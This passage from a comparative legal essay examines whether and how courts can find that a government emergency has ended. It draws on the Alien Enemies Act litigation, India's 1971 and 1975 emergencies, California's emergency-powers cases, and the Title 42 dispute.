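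The rulings also had different consequences. The states could legislate if the High Court was wrong about petrol, as they soon did, but only Congress could have given the government a new power to deport Ludecke and the others as enemy aliens if the Supreme Court had released them. Timing may also have mattered, because *Foster* was decided almost a year after *Ludecke* and nearly four years after the fighting stopped.

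The Australian judges also came close to answering the question that Frankfurter had refused to formulate. They held that a formal state of war is not enough to keep the government's wartime powers over civilian life in force after the enemy has surrendered. They did not have to declare the war over, because they were deciding only whether three sets of rules still served defence. This makes *Foster* easier to defend than a ruling that the war had ended, but it also limits the case as a precedent, because a court in a country without Australia's division of powers would have to find some other limit to enforce.

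British judges had less room to decide for themselves whether the emergency had ended. In *Willcock v Muckle* (1951), a motorist had refused to show a policeman his identity card. Parliament had introduced the cards in 1939 under an Act that would last until a formal government order declared the emergency over. The government had never made that order, so the court held that the Act was still in force and that the motorist had broken the law. But Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, criticised the police for routinely demanding the cards years after the war, and the government abolished them in February 1952. When a power lasts until an official ends it, a court may only be able to press the official to act by criticising how the power is used.

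### The Alien Enemies Act since 2025

Presidents had invoked the Alien Enemies Act only in the War of 1812 and the two world wars before President Trump invoked it in March 2025, without a declared war. He proclaimed that Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, was carrying out an invasion or predatory incursion at the direction of Nicolás Maduro's government. The proclamation made gang members liable to immediate deportation if they were Venezuelan citizens aged fourteen or over and were neither naturalized nor lawful permanent residents. The lawsuits that followed concerned whether an emergency had ever begun, rather than whether one had ended. *Ludecke* was still central to them because it is the main authority on who decides whether the Act's conditions exist.

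The Supreme Court has dealt only with procedure. In April 2025 it held that detainees must bring their challenges in the districts where the government is holding them, but that the government must give them notice and a real chance to do so. It cited *Ludecke* for the rule that courts can interpret the Act. It then barred the government from using the Act to deport Venezuelans held in northern Texas while a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, considered the case.

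In September 2025, a Fifth Circuit panel ruled two to one against the government in *W.M.M. v. Trump*. Southwick (2025) read *Ludecke* as making the President's findings of fact conclusive, so he accepted that Maduro's government was directing the gang, although the detainees said there was no basis for this. But he held that the President must state what he believes is happening, and that a court then decides whether those facts amount to an "invasion" under the Act. Southwick defined an invasion as an act of war in which a military force belonging to or directed by another country enters with hostile intent. He held that the facts in the proclamation amounted to neither an invasion nor a predatory incursion.

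Southwick found support in two later cases about the same war. In 1950 the Supreme Court said that judges could determine whether a state of war existed. In October 1951 Congress declared the war with Germany at an end, and in 1952 the Court held that the power to deport Germans under the Act had ended too. It did not ask whether the President still thought them dangerous. These cases show that courts will enforce the end of a declared war once Congress has announced it, but not that a court would find an end that nobody had announced.

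Judge Andrew Oldham dissented, and the Associated Press' *Appeals court rules Trump cannot use Alien Enemies Act* quotes his complaint that the ruling was "contrary to more than 200 years of precedent". Judge James Ho later argued along similar lines that courts do not ask whether a war declared by Congress is real, so they should not question a President's proclamation of an invasion, which the Act covers in the same sentence. He also noted that the Act covers threatened invasions, and he thought judges were poorly placed to assess a threat. He relied on Frankfurter's refusal in *Ludecke* to question the President's belief that enemy aliens were still dangerous three years after Germany's surrender.

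Ho's comparison overlooks that a declaration of war is a formal act, which a court can look up, while an invasion is an event in the world. The Act requires that event as well as the President's proclamation of it. If the proclamation alone were enough, the Act's reference to an invasion would not limit the President. Ho's point about threats is stronger, because whether a threat exists is partly a matter of judgment.

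Southwick's approach would be only a modest check on an emergency that had gone on too long. A President could prolong the emergency by finding each year that the enemy was still attacking, and a court would have to accept the finding. But he would have to describe the attack, and that description might become outdated. For example, the 2025 proclamation blamed Maduro's government, and the United States has since arrested Maduro. A detainee could argue that the invasion, if there ever was one, ended when Maduro's rule did.

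The courts have not reached that argument, and Southwick's ruling is no longer in force. The full Fifth Circuit set it aside on September 30, 2025, when it agreed to rehear the case. After the hearing, the judges learned that the government had deported all three named detainees under ordinary immigration law. An order against using the Alien Enemies Act could no longer help them, so Elrod (2026), in *W.M.M. v. Trump*, dismissed the appeal on August 13, 2026. Fourteen of the other sixteen judges joined her opinion, and the other two agreed with the result. The court also declined to let five other detainees take over the appeal, though the trial court may still allow new people to bring the case. Ho agreed that the case was moot but wanted to rule for the President anyway.

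Steve Vladeck, in *The End of the Alien Enemies*, argues that the government lost in practice. He writes that, by every public indication, it has deported nobody under the Act since March 15, 2025, and that it seems to have avoided a Supreme Court ruling it expected to lose. But he notes that no binding precedent now prevents this President or a later one from trying again. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented the detainees, has other lawsuits over the Act pending, according to El Diario NY's *¿Qué significa que Corte deseche demanda contra Ley de Enemigos Extranjeros* (2026). In La Opinión's *Corte frena desafío a la ley que Trump invocó para deportar inmigrantes* (2026), its lawyer said that the Supreme Court's order protecting the Texas detainees was still in force. That order lasts only until the Fifth Circuit has ruled and the justices have dealt with any timely petition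 for review, so the protection may soon end.

Any government could use the same tactic when someone challenges its emergency powers. If it releases the person who sued, or deals with him under an ordinary law, the court may no longer have a live case in which to decide whether the emergency exists. The tactic works best when the power is applied to one person at a time. It would have been harder to use in Australia, where petrol rationing affected every motorist.

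## India's emergencies of 1971 and 1975

The Indian government declared an emergency on the first day of its war with Pakistan in December 1971. The war lasted about two weeks, but the emergency lasted more than five years. In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government declared another emergency, over "internal disturbance", and jailed many of its opponents. Both emergencies ended in March 1977, six days apart. Several people asked Indian courts to rule that the 1971 emergency had ended with the war. Their case looked stronger than Ludecke's in 1948, because India and Pakistan had signed a peace agreement in 1972.

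Under Article 352 of the Constitution as it then stood, the President, acting on his ministers' advice, could proclaim an emergency when he was "satisfied" that war, external aggression or internal disturbance threatened India's security. A proclamation lapsed after two months unless both houses of Parliament approved it. The Lok Sabha, the elected lower house, unanimously approved the 1971 proclamation the day after the President issued it, and the upper house, the Rajya Sabha, did so the same day. After that, the proclamation needed no further vote and would last until the President revoked it.

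During an emergency, people lost the protection of Article 19, which covers freedoms such as speech and assembly. The national Parliament could legislate on matters normally left to the states, and the President could stop people from going to court to enforce their other fundamental rights. Parliament could also postpone its own election by up to a year at a time.

### A detainee's challenge in 1974

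Bhut Nath Mete was a day labourer in West Bengal whom the police accused of breaking into railway wagons and looting wheat and tea. He said a magistrate had discharged him because there was no case to answer, and the state did not deny it. In February 1973 the police arrested him under the Maintenance of Internal Security Act, which allowed detention without trial to prevent future harm, including harm to essential supplies. The state government ordered him held for twelve months or until the wartime Defence of India Act expired, whichever was later. The 1971 emergency kept that Act in force, so Mete could not know when he would be released.

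One argument for the detainee in *Bhut Nath Mete v. State of West Bengal* was that no real emergency remained, and that his detention might never end if the proclamation of emergency stayed in force. Krishna Iyer (1974), writing for himself and one other Supreme Court judge, rejected this argument. He called the issue political and wrote that "the appeal should be to the polls and not to the courts".

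Krishna Iyer reasoned that a proclamation's validity depended on whether the President was satisfied that there was a grave emergency, which was a matter of the President's own judgment. He added that courts were badly equipped to second-guess that judgment and owed respect to the other branches of government. He also drew on foreign cases. In 1920 an English court had said that only the executive could determine whether a military emergency continued. The Privy Council in London, hearing an appeal from Malaysia, had accepted that a government could act on the dangers left over from a confrontation with Indonesia that had already ended.

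Krishna Iyer also wrote that anyone who claimed the emergency was over had to prove that the President had no grounds whatever for thinking otherwise, and that Mete had hardly done so. This fits poorly with his other reasons, because if the question lay outside a court's power, the quality of Mete's evidence could not matter. Later judges could therefore read the case as barring courts from deciding whether an emergency has ended, or as allowing them to decide but placing a very heavy burden on the challenger. Krishna Iyer described the political question doctrine as a practical response to the limits of courts, not a constitutional taboo, and he accepted that prolonging an emergency without any basis "may devalue democracy".

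The Court freed Mete anyway, because the police had sent the authorities a dossier that nobody had shown him. It described him as poor and uneducated, and included allegations that he mixed with notorious wagon breakers and had committed other crimes that frightened neighbours had not reported. Article 22 of the Constitution gave detainees the right to know the case against them and to answer it, and Mete could not answer allegations he had never seen. Krishna Iyer added that Mete's poverty and illiteracy were "outrageously irrelevant".

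Mete could therefore successfully challenge his detention, but not the emergency that threatened to prolong it. This was enough for him but helped other detainees much less, because the government could lawfully hold the next man by showing him his file, and the emergency would continue.

### What the government told Parliament

Later in 1974 a member of Parliament asked the government in writing why the emergency was continuing. The government's answer in August mentioned the economic situation as well as security, and the opposition objected. The Lok Sabha's *Statement re-Continuance in Force of the Proclamation of Emergency* (1974) records the response that the Home Minister, Uma Shankar Dikshit, gave on September 9. He said that security had been the decisive consideration, and added that relations with Pakistan were not yet fully normalized. He said the August answer had mentioned the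 economy only because the government was using the Defence of India Rules against economic offences. The copy he had circulated described this as part of the situation "taken into account by the Government", but he left those words out when he read the statement aloud.

Shyamnandan Mishra, an opposition member, asked whether the government could continue the emergency for a reason that Parliament had never approved. He said the Prime Minister herself had stated that the emergency was now economic and not a war emergency, and that the Constitution had a separate procedure for financial emergencies. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, who later became prime minister, called it a joke that Rules produced by the emergency were now a reason to keep it. The American justices in *Hamilton* had used similarly circular reasoning when they treated government control of the railways as a sign that the war emergency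 continued. Another member, Jyotirmoy Bosu, claimed that the government was using the emergency to hold at least 8,000 political prisoners without trial. The Speaker did not allow a debate, and many opposition members walked out.

Dikshit's security argument had some basis at the time. India and Pakistan did not restore postal and telephone links until November 1974, and they signed a trade agreement later that month. A court that required only a rational basis could have upheld the emergency that September, though it would have found that harder by 1976.

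The opposition had nevertheless found evidence that a court could use. If the Prime Minister did say that there was no war emergency, she was the person best placed to know. The use of wartime rules against economic offences shows that the government had a reason to keep the emergency even if the danger from Pakistan had passed, though it does not prove that the danger had passed. Krishna Iyer had told Mete's side to appeal to the voters. Before the next election, Parliament was the obvious place to make that appeal, but its members could only listen to a statement because the Constitution did not require them to renew the emergency.

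### How detainees lost their right to go to court

On June 25, 1975, the President proclaimed an emergency on the ground of internal disturbance. When the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, debated the proclamation in July, a member, Krishan Kant, said that many of his colleagues were missing from the benches and that Jayaprakash Narayan, a leading critic of the government, was in prison (*Statutory Resolution Seeking Approval of the Proclamation of Emergency*, 1975). Both houses approved the proclamation.

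Parliament also passed the 38th Amendment, which made the President's satisfaction "final and conclusive" and barred every court from considering whether a proclamation, or its "continued operation", was valid. Krishna Iyer had described staying out of political questions as judicial self-restraint, but the amendment made it compulsory for courts to stay out of both the decision to declare an emergency and the decision to continue it.

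Two days after the proclamation, the President suspended the right to go to court to enforce three articles of the Constitution. Article 14 guarantees equality before the law, Article 21 protects life and personal liberty, and Article 22 contains the safeguards that had freed Mete. The suspension would last only while the proclamations of 1971 and 1975 were "both in force". If a court had held that the 1971 war proclamation was no longer in force, the suspension would have ended by its own terms, and the court would not have had to rule on the events of 1975.

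Detainees across the country still asked the High Courts, the senior courts in the states, to release them. Ray (1976), in *Additional District Magistrate, Jabalpur v. Shivakant Shukla*, known as *ADM Jabalpur*, summarized what seven of these courts had held. They would not enforce purely procedural rules, but they could check whether a detention met the basic conditions of the Maintenance of Internal Security Act, whether it rested on relevant material, and whether the official had acted in bad faith. They held that they could not review whether the emergency was justified or whether the government was continuing it in bad faith.

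The government appealed, and in April 1976 the Supreme Court ruled in its favor, four to one. The detainees had argued that the suspension might let Parliament pass harsher laws but could not let officials ignore existing ones. Chief Justice A. N. Ray answered that a claim of unlawful detention in substance sought to enforce the suspended rights, so no court could hear it. He also wrote that extraordinary powers were "limited to the period of the emergency" and that the safeguard of liberty was the good sense of the people and a representative government. But the High Courts had refused to consider whether the government was prolonging the emergency in bad faith, and Parliament had postponed the next election two months earlier.

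Justice H. R. Khanna dissented, arguing that the right not to be imprisoned without legal authority was older than the Constitution and did not come from Article 21 alone, so the President could not abolish it by suspending that article. Neither Khanna nor the majority had to decide whether the emergency still existed, because the appeals concerned only the detainees' access to the courts.

India later restored the right to challenge a detention in court during an emergency. The 44th Amendment, passed in 1978, stopped the President from suspending the enforcement of Article 21. In 2017 the Supreme Court overruled its 1976 decision in *ADM Jabalpur* in *Puttaswamy*, a privacy case. Neither change settled whether a detainee can also ask a court to find that the emergency itself is over.

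### The appeal to the polls

In February 1974 Krishna Iyer recommended an appeal to the polls. The next general election was then due by March 1976. In February 1976 Parliament extended the Lok Sabha's five-year term by a year, and in November the law minister introduced a bill to extend it again. Sezhiyan, an opposition member, objected that parliamentary democracy requires members to go before the people within a limited period (Lok Sabha, *House of the People (Extension of Duration) Amendment Bill*, 1976). In the upper house, Abu Abraham said that he would vote for the bill "somewhat reluctantly", believing that this would be the last postponement (Rajya Sabha, *The House of the People (Extension of Duration) Amendment Bill, 1976*, 1976). Another speaker in that debate quoted a leader of the ruling party's youth wing, who had called it a minor issue whether elections came a year earlier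 or later.

Parliament could extend its term only during an emergency. Its first extension law mentioned both proclamations, but Justice P. N. Bhagwati later reasoned that either one was enough. By his reasoning, the government could rely on the emergency Mete had challenged to delay the election at which voters were supposed to judge it. Krishna Iyer could not have known this would happen, but when he gave his advice, the Constitution already allowed Parliament to postpone elections.

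Voters eventually ended both emergencies. Gandhi called an election for March 1977, although the second extension allowed her to wait another year, and she lost. The acting President revoked the 1975 proclamation on March 21 and, after the victorious Janata party had formed a government, the 1971 proclamation on March 27. *Babu Rao Alias P.B. Samant v. Union of India* (Venkataramiah, 1987) reproduces the text of both revocations. The election is good evidence for leaving emergencies to politics, because it did what no Indian court had been willing to do. But it came three years after Mete's case, and the Prime Minister chose its timing. A court can more confidently leave an emergency to voters when the government cannot use the emergency to delay the election.

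### New grounds and regular votes

The Janata government's 44th Amendment also rewrote the rules for declaring an emergency. It replaced "internal disturbance" with "armed rebellion" as a ground for one, according to *Supreme but Not Infallible* (2004), a collection of essays on the Supreme Court. The whole cabinet must now recommend a proclamation to the President in writing. Critics of the 1975 emergency had complained that Gandhi advised the President to declare it without consulting her ministers. The amendment also removed the ban on judicial review that Parliament had added in 1975.

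Parliament now has to vote more often, under a procedure described in CSJMU's university lecture note *Position of Fundamental Rights during Emergency* (2022). Both houses must approve a proclamation within a month, by a majority of all their members and two thirds of those voting. The emergency then lasts six months unless Parliament passes another resolution to extend it, which it can do any number of times.

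Under these rules, Dikshit could not have kept the 1971 emergency going in September 1974 by making a statement that nobody was allowed to debate. His government would have needed to win a vote about every six months, and members could have asked each time what danger remained. A government with a large enough majority could still win every vote. The votes also offer less protection if the government has jailed some of the members who would vote against it, as Krishan Kant's remark about the empty benches suggests.

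### Could a court order an emergency to end?

The 1971 emergency came before the Supreme Court of India again in *Minerva Mills Ltd. v. Union of India* (1980), in which a textile company fighting nationalization challenged several constitutional amendments. The company argued that the Lok Sabha had no legal existence when it passed two of them in 1976. The house's term had run out on March 18, 1976, and Parliament could extend it only during an emergency, but the company said the war emergency had ended years before. It pointed out that the fighting stopped on December 16, 1971, and that India and Pakistan had since signed a peace agreement, reopened postal links and agreed to trade. It also cited statements by the Prime Minister and other ministers.

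Bhagwati, who had been in the *ADM Jabalpur* majority, addressed this argument in a separate opinion. He said courts can always decide whether an official has exceeded his constitutional powers, even though emergencies are political. But the only limit on the President's power here was that he had to be satisfied that a grave emergency existed. Borrowing Brennan's phrase from *Baker v. Carr*, Bhagwati said there were no judicially manageable standards for testing that judgment, so courts could not ask whether the facts behind it were correct or sufficient.

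Courts could intervene only if the President had not really been satisfied at all, because his decision was absurd, in bad faith or based on wholly irrelevant grounds. Bhagwati interpreted the 38th Amendment as allowing this narrow review, since a complete ban on review would have damaged the basic structure of the Constitution. He admitted that challengers would still rarely succeed, because they would not know what facts the government had relied on.

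He then concluded that a valid emergency does not lapse when the danger passes, because Article 352 listed the ways a proclamation could end and a change in circumstances was not among them. He relied on Sarkar (1966), in *P. L. Lakhanpal v. Union of India*, where a detainee had argued that the emergency dating from the war with China in October 1962 had lapsed because the danger had passed, and had lost for the same reason.

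However, Bhagwati suggested that a court might order the government to revoke an emergency if there was clear and convincing evidence of "no justification at all" for continuing it. The judges would have to be "satisfied beyond doubt", and the government would have to be prolonging the emergency in bad faith or for some other purpose. The proclamation would remain in force until the government revoked it. Bhagwati rejected the company's argument about the Lok Sabha because nobody had revoked the 1971 proclamation before the house extended its term. The company still won part of its case, since the Court struck down two sections of a 1976 amendment for other reasons.

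Under Holmes's reasoning in *Chastleton*, a court could hold that an emergency law had lapsed at some earlier date. On Bhagwati's approach, the emergency ends only when the government revokes it, and measures that depended on it remain valid for the period before revocation. This approach protects people who relied on laws that Parliament passed during the emergency. But it does not help someone whose rights the government suspended after the danger had passed, unless a court acts while the suspension is still in force.

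Bhagwati's suggestion has limited authority. The other four judges did not join his opinion, and he did not need the suggestion to decide the case. He also had to distinguish *Bhut Nath Mete*, which he read as leaving open whether courts could review an emergency and as rejecting Mete's argument only for lack of evidence. This reading is generous, since Krishna Iyer had plainly called the issue "political, not justiciable". In *Waman Rao*, another challenge to the 1976 amendments, Chief Justice Y. V. Chandrachud declined to decide whether courts could review the declaration of an emergency. He wrote that the Court was "ill-equipped" to say whether continuing the emergency was justified after the fighting with Pakistan stopped.

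Baburao Samant, a taxpayer who argued his own case, raised the question again in 1977 when he challenged the income and wealth tax rates for 1976. He too argued that the Lok Sabha had outlived its lawful term. The Supreme Court did not decide the case until December 1987. Justice Venkataramiah followed *Waman Rao* because Samant had no new evidence of bad faith. He also rejected an argument that both proclamations had lapsed after two months because the government had not published Parliament's approvals in the official gazette. He held that publishing them in the record of parliamentary debates was enough.

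By 1987 a judge could look back on the whole emergency without fear of disrupting the country's defence. But a ruling for Samant would have called into question every law the Lok Sabha had passed in its extended term. A court that waits until an emergency is over may have better evidence about when the danger passed, but it also has a stronger practical reason not to find that the emergency ended early.

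### Looking at the material behind a proclamation

The Supreme Court of India was more willing to examine the government's evidence in *S.R. Bommai v. Union of India* (1994), which concerned a different emergency power. Article 356 lets the President take over a state when its government "cannot be carried on" in accordance with the Constitution. In April 1989, twenty legislators in Karnataka wrote to the governor to say that they had lost confidence in the chief minister, S. R. Bommai. Three days later, seven of them said that someone had misled them into signing. Bommai offered to prove his majority with a vote in the assembly, but the President took over the state first.

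Justice P. B. Sawant, writing for himself and one colleague, held that the President's satisfaction must rest on objective material from which a reasonable person could reach the same conclusion. A court may review whether the material exists, is relevant and supports the President's inference, but not whether it is sufficient. Once the challenger has made a plausible case, the government must show that it had such material. Sawant held that the ministers' advice to the President is confidential but the material behind it is not, although the government can claim privilege, subject to review by a court. He added that the material would be hard to keep secret because Parliament must debate it when deciding whether to approve the takeover.

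This approach addresses the problem, which Bhagwati had admitted, that a challenger usually does not know what the government knew. A court could also apply it to a national emergency, since Article 352 also depends on the President's satisfaction and Sawant discussed the two articles together. But the question in Karnataka was easier than the one about the 1971 war, because a vote in the assembly would have settled whether Bommai had a majority. No similar test was available for whether Pakistan still threatened India.

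*Bommai* also concerned the decision to invoke an emergency power. Under the 44th Amendment, Parliament extends a national emergency by vote, without a new finding by the President. A challenger who accepts that the emergency was valid at first would therefore have to persuade a court to examine the basis for Parliament's vote, or to hold that the government must revoke the proclamation despite the vote. Bhagwati thought a court might order a revocation in a very clear case, but when he wrote about the 1971 emergency, Parliament had voted on it only once, on the emergency's second day.

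## A legal duty to end an emergency: California's power crisis and the pandemic

The Indian Constitution did not require the government to end an emergency once the danger had passed, so Bhagwati had to infer a duty that a court might enforce. The California Emergency Services Act explicitly requires the governor to end a state of emergency "at the earliest possible date that ...". The two houses of the legislature can also end one by resolution. An emergency therefore ends when the governor signs a termination or the legislature votes for one, but the Act limits the governor's choice of when to sign.

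### The power crisis of 2001

On January 17, 2001, Governor Gray Davis proclaimed an emergency after electricity shortages caused blackouts affecting millions of Californians. Prices had risen so steeply that the main utilities could no longer buy enough power. Davis ordered the state's Department of Water Resources to buy it and suspended the rules that normally required the state to advertise its contracts and invite competing bids.

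In June 2002 Lewis Uhler, president of the National Tax-Limitation Committee, wrote to Davis that the crisis had "long since subsided" and asked him to give up his emergency powers. Davis refused. That October Uhler, the committee and a state senator sued for a writ of mandate, a court order that makes an official carry out a legal duty. Davis's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case before hearing any evidence, because the Act names only the governor and the legislature as able to end an emergency. The trial judge agreed that this was "not the type of case that is appropriate for judicial review".

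The California Court of Appeal disagreed with her in *Nat. Tax-Limit. Com. v. Schwarzenegger* (2003), though it too rejected part of the plaintiffs' argument. They had said that once the crisis was over, Davis had no discretion left and had to proclaim the emergency's end. The court reasoned that because the Act lets the governor judge whether an emergency exists, it must also let him judge when to end it. But California courts had long corrected officials who abused their discretion, and when only one choice was reasonable, they could order an official to make it. A court could therefore order a governor to find that conditions warranted ending the emergency, and then to proclaim its end.

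Davis argued that this was a political question, citing the lack of judicial standards and the need for policy choices, two of Brennan's factors from *Baker v. Carr*. The court took its standards from the conditions for proclaiming an emergency. To proclaim an energy emergency, a governor had to find that a rapid, unforeseen shortage had put people or property in extreme peril, that dealing with it required measures beyond the powers of the state's utilities regulator, and that local authorities could not cope. If the shortage and the peril had both ended, no reasonable governor could keep the emergency in force. The court quoted Brennan's passage on the end of wars, which includes Holmes's line about obvious mistakes.

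The conditions for declaring an emergency are a practical test of whether it has ended, because the legislature has already written them and the governor has already said how the facts met them. A judge can find out whether the blackouts have stopped, but it is harder to decide whether the emergency is over if they stopped because the state was buying the power. The shortage might return as soon as the emergency purchases ended, and a governor could reasonably call that a continuing emergency. The plaintiffs could answer that the state should by then be buying power under ordinary law. The court did not have to resolve this dispute, because at that stage it had to assume that the plaintiffs' facts were true.

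The court also limited its ruling. It accepted that it could not order the legislature to vote for an end to the emergency. It stressed that a statute both gave Davis his powers and restricted them, so the reasoning would not easily apply to a leader who claimed emergency powers directly from a constitution. The governor would win whenever "reasonable minds could differ" about whether the shortage or the peril continued, and the court warned that it "may be a rare case" in which a plaintiff could prove an abuse of discretion. This standard is close to the rational basis test, under which the hotel owner in the flood example would probably lose.

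### What the ruling is worth

No court decided whether California's power crisis had ended by October 2002. Davis proclaimed the end of the emergency on November 13, 2003, less than two weeks before the appeal was due for argument. The lawsuit may have had little influence on his decision, because voters had recalled him the month before and he was about to leave office. Both sides then asked the court to dismiss the appeal as moot, since a ruling would no longer change anything. The court dismissed it, but first decided the legal question because it was of continuing public interest and likely to come up again.

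There is a good argument for deciding the case even though it was moot. Davis held the powers for nearly three years, and without a ruling a later governor could do the same and give them up just before a hearing, a problem that the Alien Enemies Act case also raised. But a court that decides a moot case has nobody to protect, and here the court also had no evidence. It is easy to say that a governor must end an emergency when there is plainly no shortage, but a trial might have shown how a judge should rule when reserves are thin and a hot summer is coming.

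The ruling soon lost its legal force as well. The California Supreme Court declined to review it but ordered it "depublished", according to *When Will California's State Of Emergency End?*, a commentary from the start of the pandemic. As the law firm Horvitz & Levy (2011) explains, a depublished opinion can't be cited as precedent, but under the court's rules depublication doesn't indicate whether the court thought the opinion was correct. The court may have disliked the reasoning, or only objected to settling so large a question in a moot case. In 2026 it asked for comments on letting lawyers cite unpublished appeals court opinions (*Publication and Citation of Appellate Opinions; Service of Requests for Depublication*). If that change extended to depublished opinions, lawyers could cite the 2003 opinion again.

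Lawyers can still make the court's argument because it rests almost entirely on older cases that they can still cite. Krishna Iyer had left Bhut Nath Mete's complaint for voters to decide. The California judges gave reasons for hearing a similar complaint in court, but no later California court is bound to accept or reject those reasons.

A California trial judge once ordered a governor to revoke an emergency, but the dispute was over whether he could declare it in the first place. In October 2006 Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger declared an emergency in the state's prisons, where about 1,500 inmates were sleeping in triple bunks in gymnasiums and other common areas, and the state contracted with private prisons elsewhere to take some of them. The prison officers' union sued. The judge agreed that the overcrowding put people in extreme peril, but she thought the Act did not cover a problem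 that was entirely the state's to manage. An appeals court read the Act more broadly and reversed her in *California Correctional Peace Officers' Association v. Schwarzenegger* (2008). The union had also argued that the Act was meant for acute emergencies, which begin at an observable time and allow the state to recover. The court dismissed this argument in one sentence. If a governor can declare an emergency over a condition as chronic as overcrowding, the passage of time will seldom show that the emergency has ended.

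### The duty to terminate in the pandemic

Governor Gavin Newsom proclaimed an emergency over COVID-19 on March 4, 2020. His duty to end it first mattered in court as a reason to uphold his powers. Two state legislators argued that the Act handed him the legislature's job, and in May 2021 the same appeals court that had decided the power crisis case ruled unanimously against them, KQED reported. The court acknowledged that the Act set few standards for what a governor could order. But it considered safeguards against arbitrary use of power more important than standards, and the safeguard it cited was the governor's duty to end the emergency as soon as conditions warranted.

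The California court also used the duty to end an emergency to distinguish a Michigan decision. In 2020 the Michigan Supreme Court had struck down a similar emergency law as an unconstitutional transfer of legislative power. According to the Orange County Board of Education's *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate* (2021), the California judges quoted the Michigan court's objections to the law's "expansiveness, its indefinite duration, and its inadequate standards", and said that California's law, unlike Michigan's, did not let an emergency run on indefinitely. The Michigan court could end its governor's powers under that law without finding that the pandemic had eased, because the statute itself put no adequate end on them. Such a ruling is simpler for a judge than weighing infection rates, but it also removes the power for future emergencies. A legislature could try to avoid one by adding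 a duty to terminate that no court ever enforces.

The Orange County board tried to enforce California's duty in August 2021, when it and Children's Health Defense, an anti-vaccination group founded by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., petitioned the California Supreme Court to order an end to the emergency. The court refused eight days later without hearing the case. At the Lectern's *Supreme Court rejects challenge to continuation of Governor's emergency declaration* (2021) described the refusal as typical of the court's "hands-off posture" towards pandemic orders. In November the board started again in a local trial court, which could not decline to hear the case.

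The Orange County Board of Education's lawyers relied on Newsom's own statements. On June 11, 2021, he ended his stay-at-home order, declaring that Californians had "successfully curbed the spread" of the virus, but he kept the emergency in force to preserve "flexibility". The board's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2021) also quoted a brief that his office filed in another case that summer, while the emergency continued. In the brief, his office said that hospitals no longer faced being overwhelmed and that a return to the earlier level of cases and deaths was unlikely. It was arguing that a challenge to the old restrictions was moot, and according to the board, it won.

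These arguments were shrewd because the judge could accept them without deciding any medical question. But the two positions can be reconciled, since a governor might believe that he will not need to close businesses again and still want emergency powers to staff hospitals and run vaccination sites. That was roughly the state's answer in the Los Angeles Times' *Orange County Board of Education sues Newsom over COVID-19 state of emergency* (2021). The brief was also partly a forecast, and Holmes had called a legislature's forecasts prophecy. On December 1, eight days after the board sued, officials confirmed the first American case of the Omicron variant, in San Francisco, and a very large wave of infections followed that winter. A judge who had held Newsom to what he said in June would have ended the emergency just before that wave.

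In *Tentative Ruling*, Howard (2022) refused in August 2022 to order an immediate end to the emergency. California judges use tentative rulings to announce how they expect to decide. By then, about 5% of the emergency provisions remained. They supported testing and vaccination, let health workers from other states practise in California and banned profiteering on infant formula. Without citing the 2003 court, Howard applied nearly the same test, asking whether Newsom's choice was so unreasonable that it had to be an abuse of discretion. He thought it reasonable to believe that conditions did not yet warrant a complete end. The state had offered an expert's statement and recent emergency declarations by other governors. The board's expert specialized in crisis communication and emergency preparedness, and Howard excluded most of his opinions because he had no apparent training in virology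 and cited no evidence for them.

The outcome seems right on that evidence, but Howard went further than he needed to when he observed that even the science was in dispute and called these "political disputes" that he could not resolve at that stage. If any scientific disagreement makes the end of an emergency a political matter, the duty to terminate can bind a governor only when nobody still argues that the emergency continues.

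In a second tentative ruling that September, Howard found that the board had no standing because it had not identified any current order that harmed it. He also wrote that ending an emergency lay "solely within the discretion" of the governor, which is hard to reconcile with his test from August. He allowed the plaintiffs to amend their claim. Newsom ended the emergency on February 28, 2023, without a court order.

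The ruling on standing points to a difficulty in enforcing such a duty late in an emergency. As a governor withdraws his harshest orders, the case for ending the emergency gets stronger, but fewer people can show that it harms them. He can still issue new orders, but the possibility that he will is not usually enough to sue over. The plaintiffs of 2002 had asked for a writ of mandate, which California sometimes allows citizens to seek simply to see the law obeyed. The board's second lawsuit instead asked for a declaration and an injunction, and Howard held that citizens could not claim standing on that basis in an ordinary civil suit.

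Withdrawing an order does not always end a challenge to it. A business called Ghost Golf contested the Blueprint, the tiered system of restrictions that Newsom's administration introduced in August 2020 and later rescinded. The California Court of Appeal refused the state's request to dismiss the appeal as moot, but then upheld the restrictions, following the 2021 ruling on the Act. The duty to terminate therefore helped the state defend its powers at least twice during the pandemic, once directly and once through that precedent, and did not help anyone end them. SCOCAblog's *The Governor’s Powers Under the Emergency Services Act*, by two California lawyers, had predicted that judges would step in only against bad faith or abuse. It had expected more from the legislature, which can take its powers back by resolution at any time, but the legislature left Newsom's emergency in place.

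### Title 42: an emergency measure the government wanted to end

In the California cases, challengers wanted to end an emergency that the government wanted to keep. The positions were reversed in the dispute over Title 42 of the federal code. In March 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used its authority under that title to let border officials expel migrants quickly, usually without hearing their asylum claims. The stated purpose was to keep COVID-19 from spreading in crowded border stations. In April 2022, the CDC decided that the measure was no longer necessary and announced that it would end on May 23.

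A group of states sued, fearing the cost of more arrivals, and three days before the policy was due to end, a federal judge in Louisiana ordered the government to continue it. He held that the CDC should have given notice and invited public comment before ending the policy. He did not find that the virus still justified expulsions. Such procedures are usually meant to make officials justify the burdens they impose, but here they kept an emergency burden in place after the responsible agency had decided the reason for it was gone.

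Migrant families had meanwhile brought their own case in Washington, and in November 2022 a judge there struck the policy down as arbitrary. The federal government appealed but did not ask to keep the policy running in the meantime. Nineteen states tried to join the case to defend the policy themselves, but the appeals court turned them down because they had asked too late. On December 27, in *Arizona v. Mayorkas*, the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend the Washington judge's ruling while it considered whether the states could join. The majority gave no view on whether there was still a health emergency. As the majority noted, the Court's order did not itself stop the government from changing the policy, but the Louisiana ruling still did.

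Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. He pointed out that the states did not seriously dispute that the public health reason for the expulsions had lapsed. Even if they were allowed to join the case and proved that the policy had been lawful when the CDC adopted it, they would be defending a response to an emergency that was over. Their real concern was the number of people crossing the border. Gorsuch accepted that this might be a crisis, but he thought courts should not prolong an order made for one emergency because elected officials had failed to deal with a different one.

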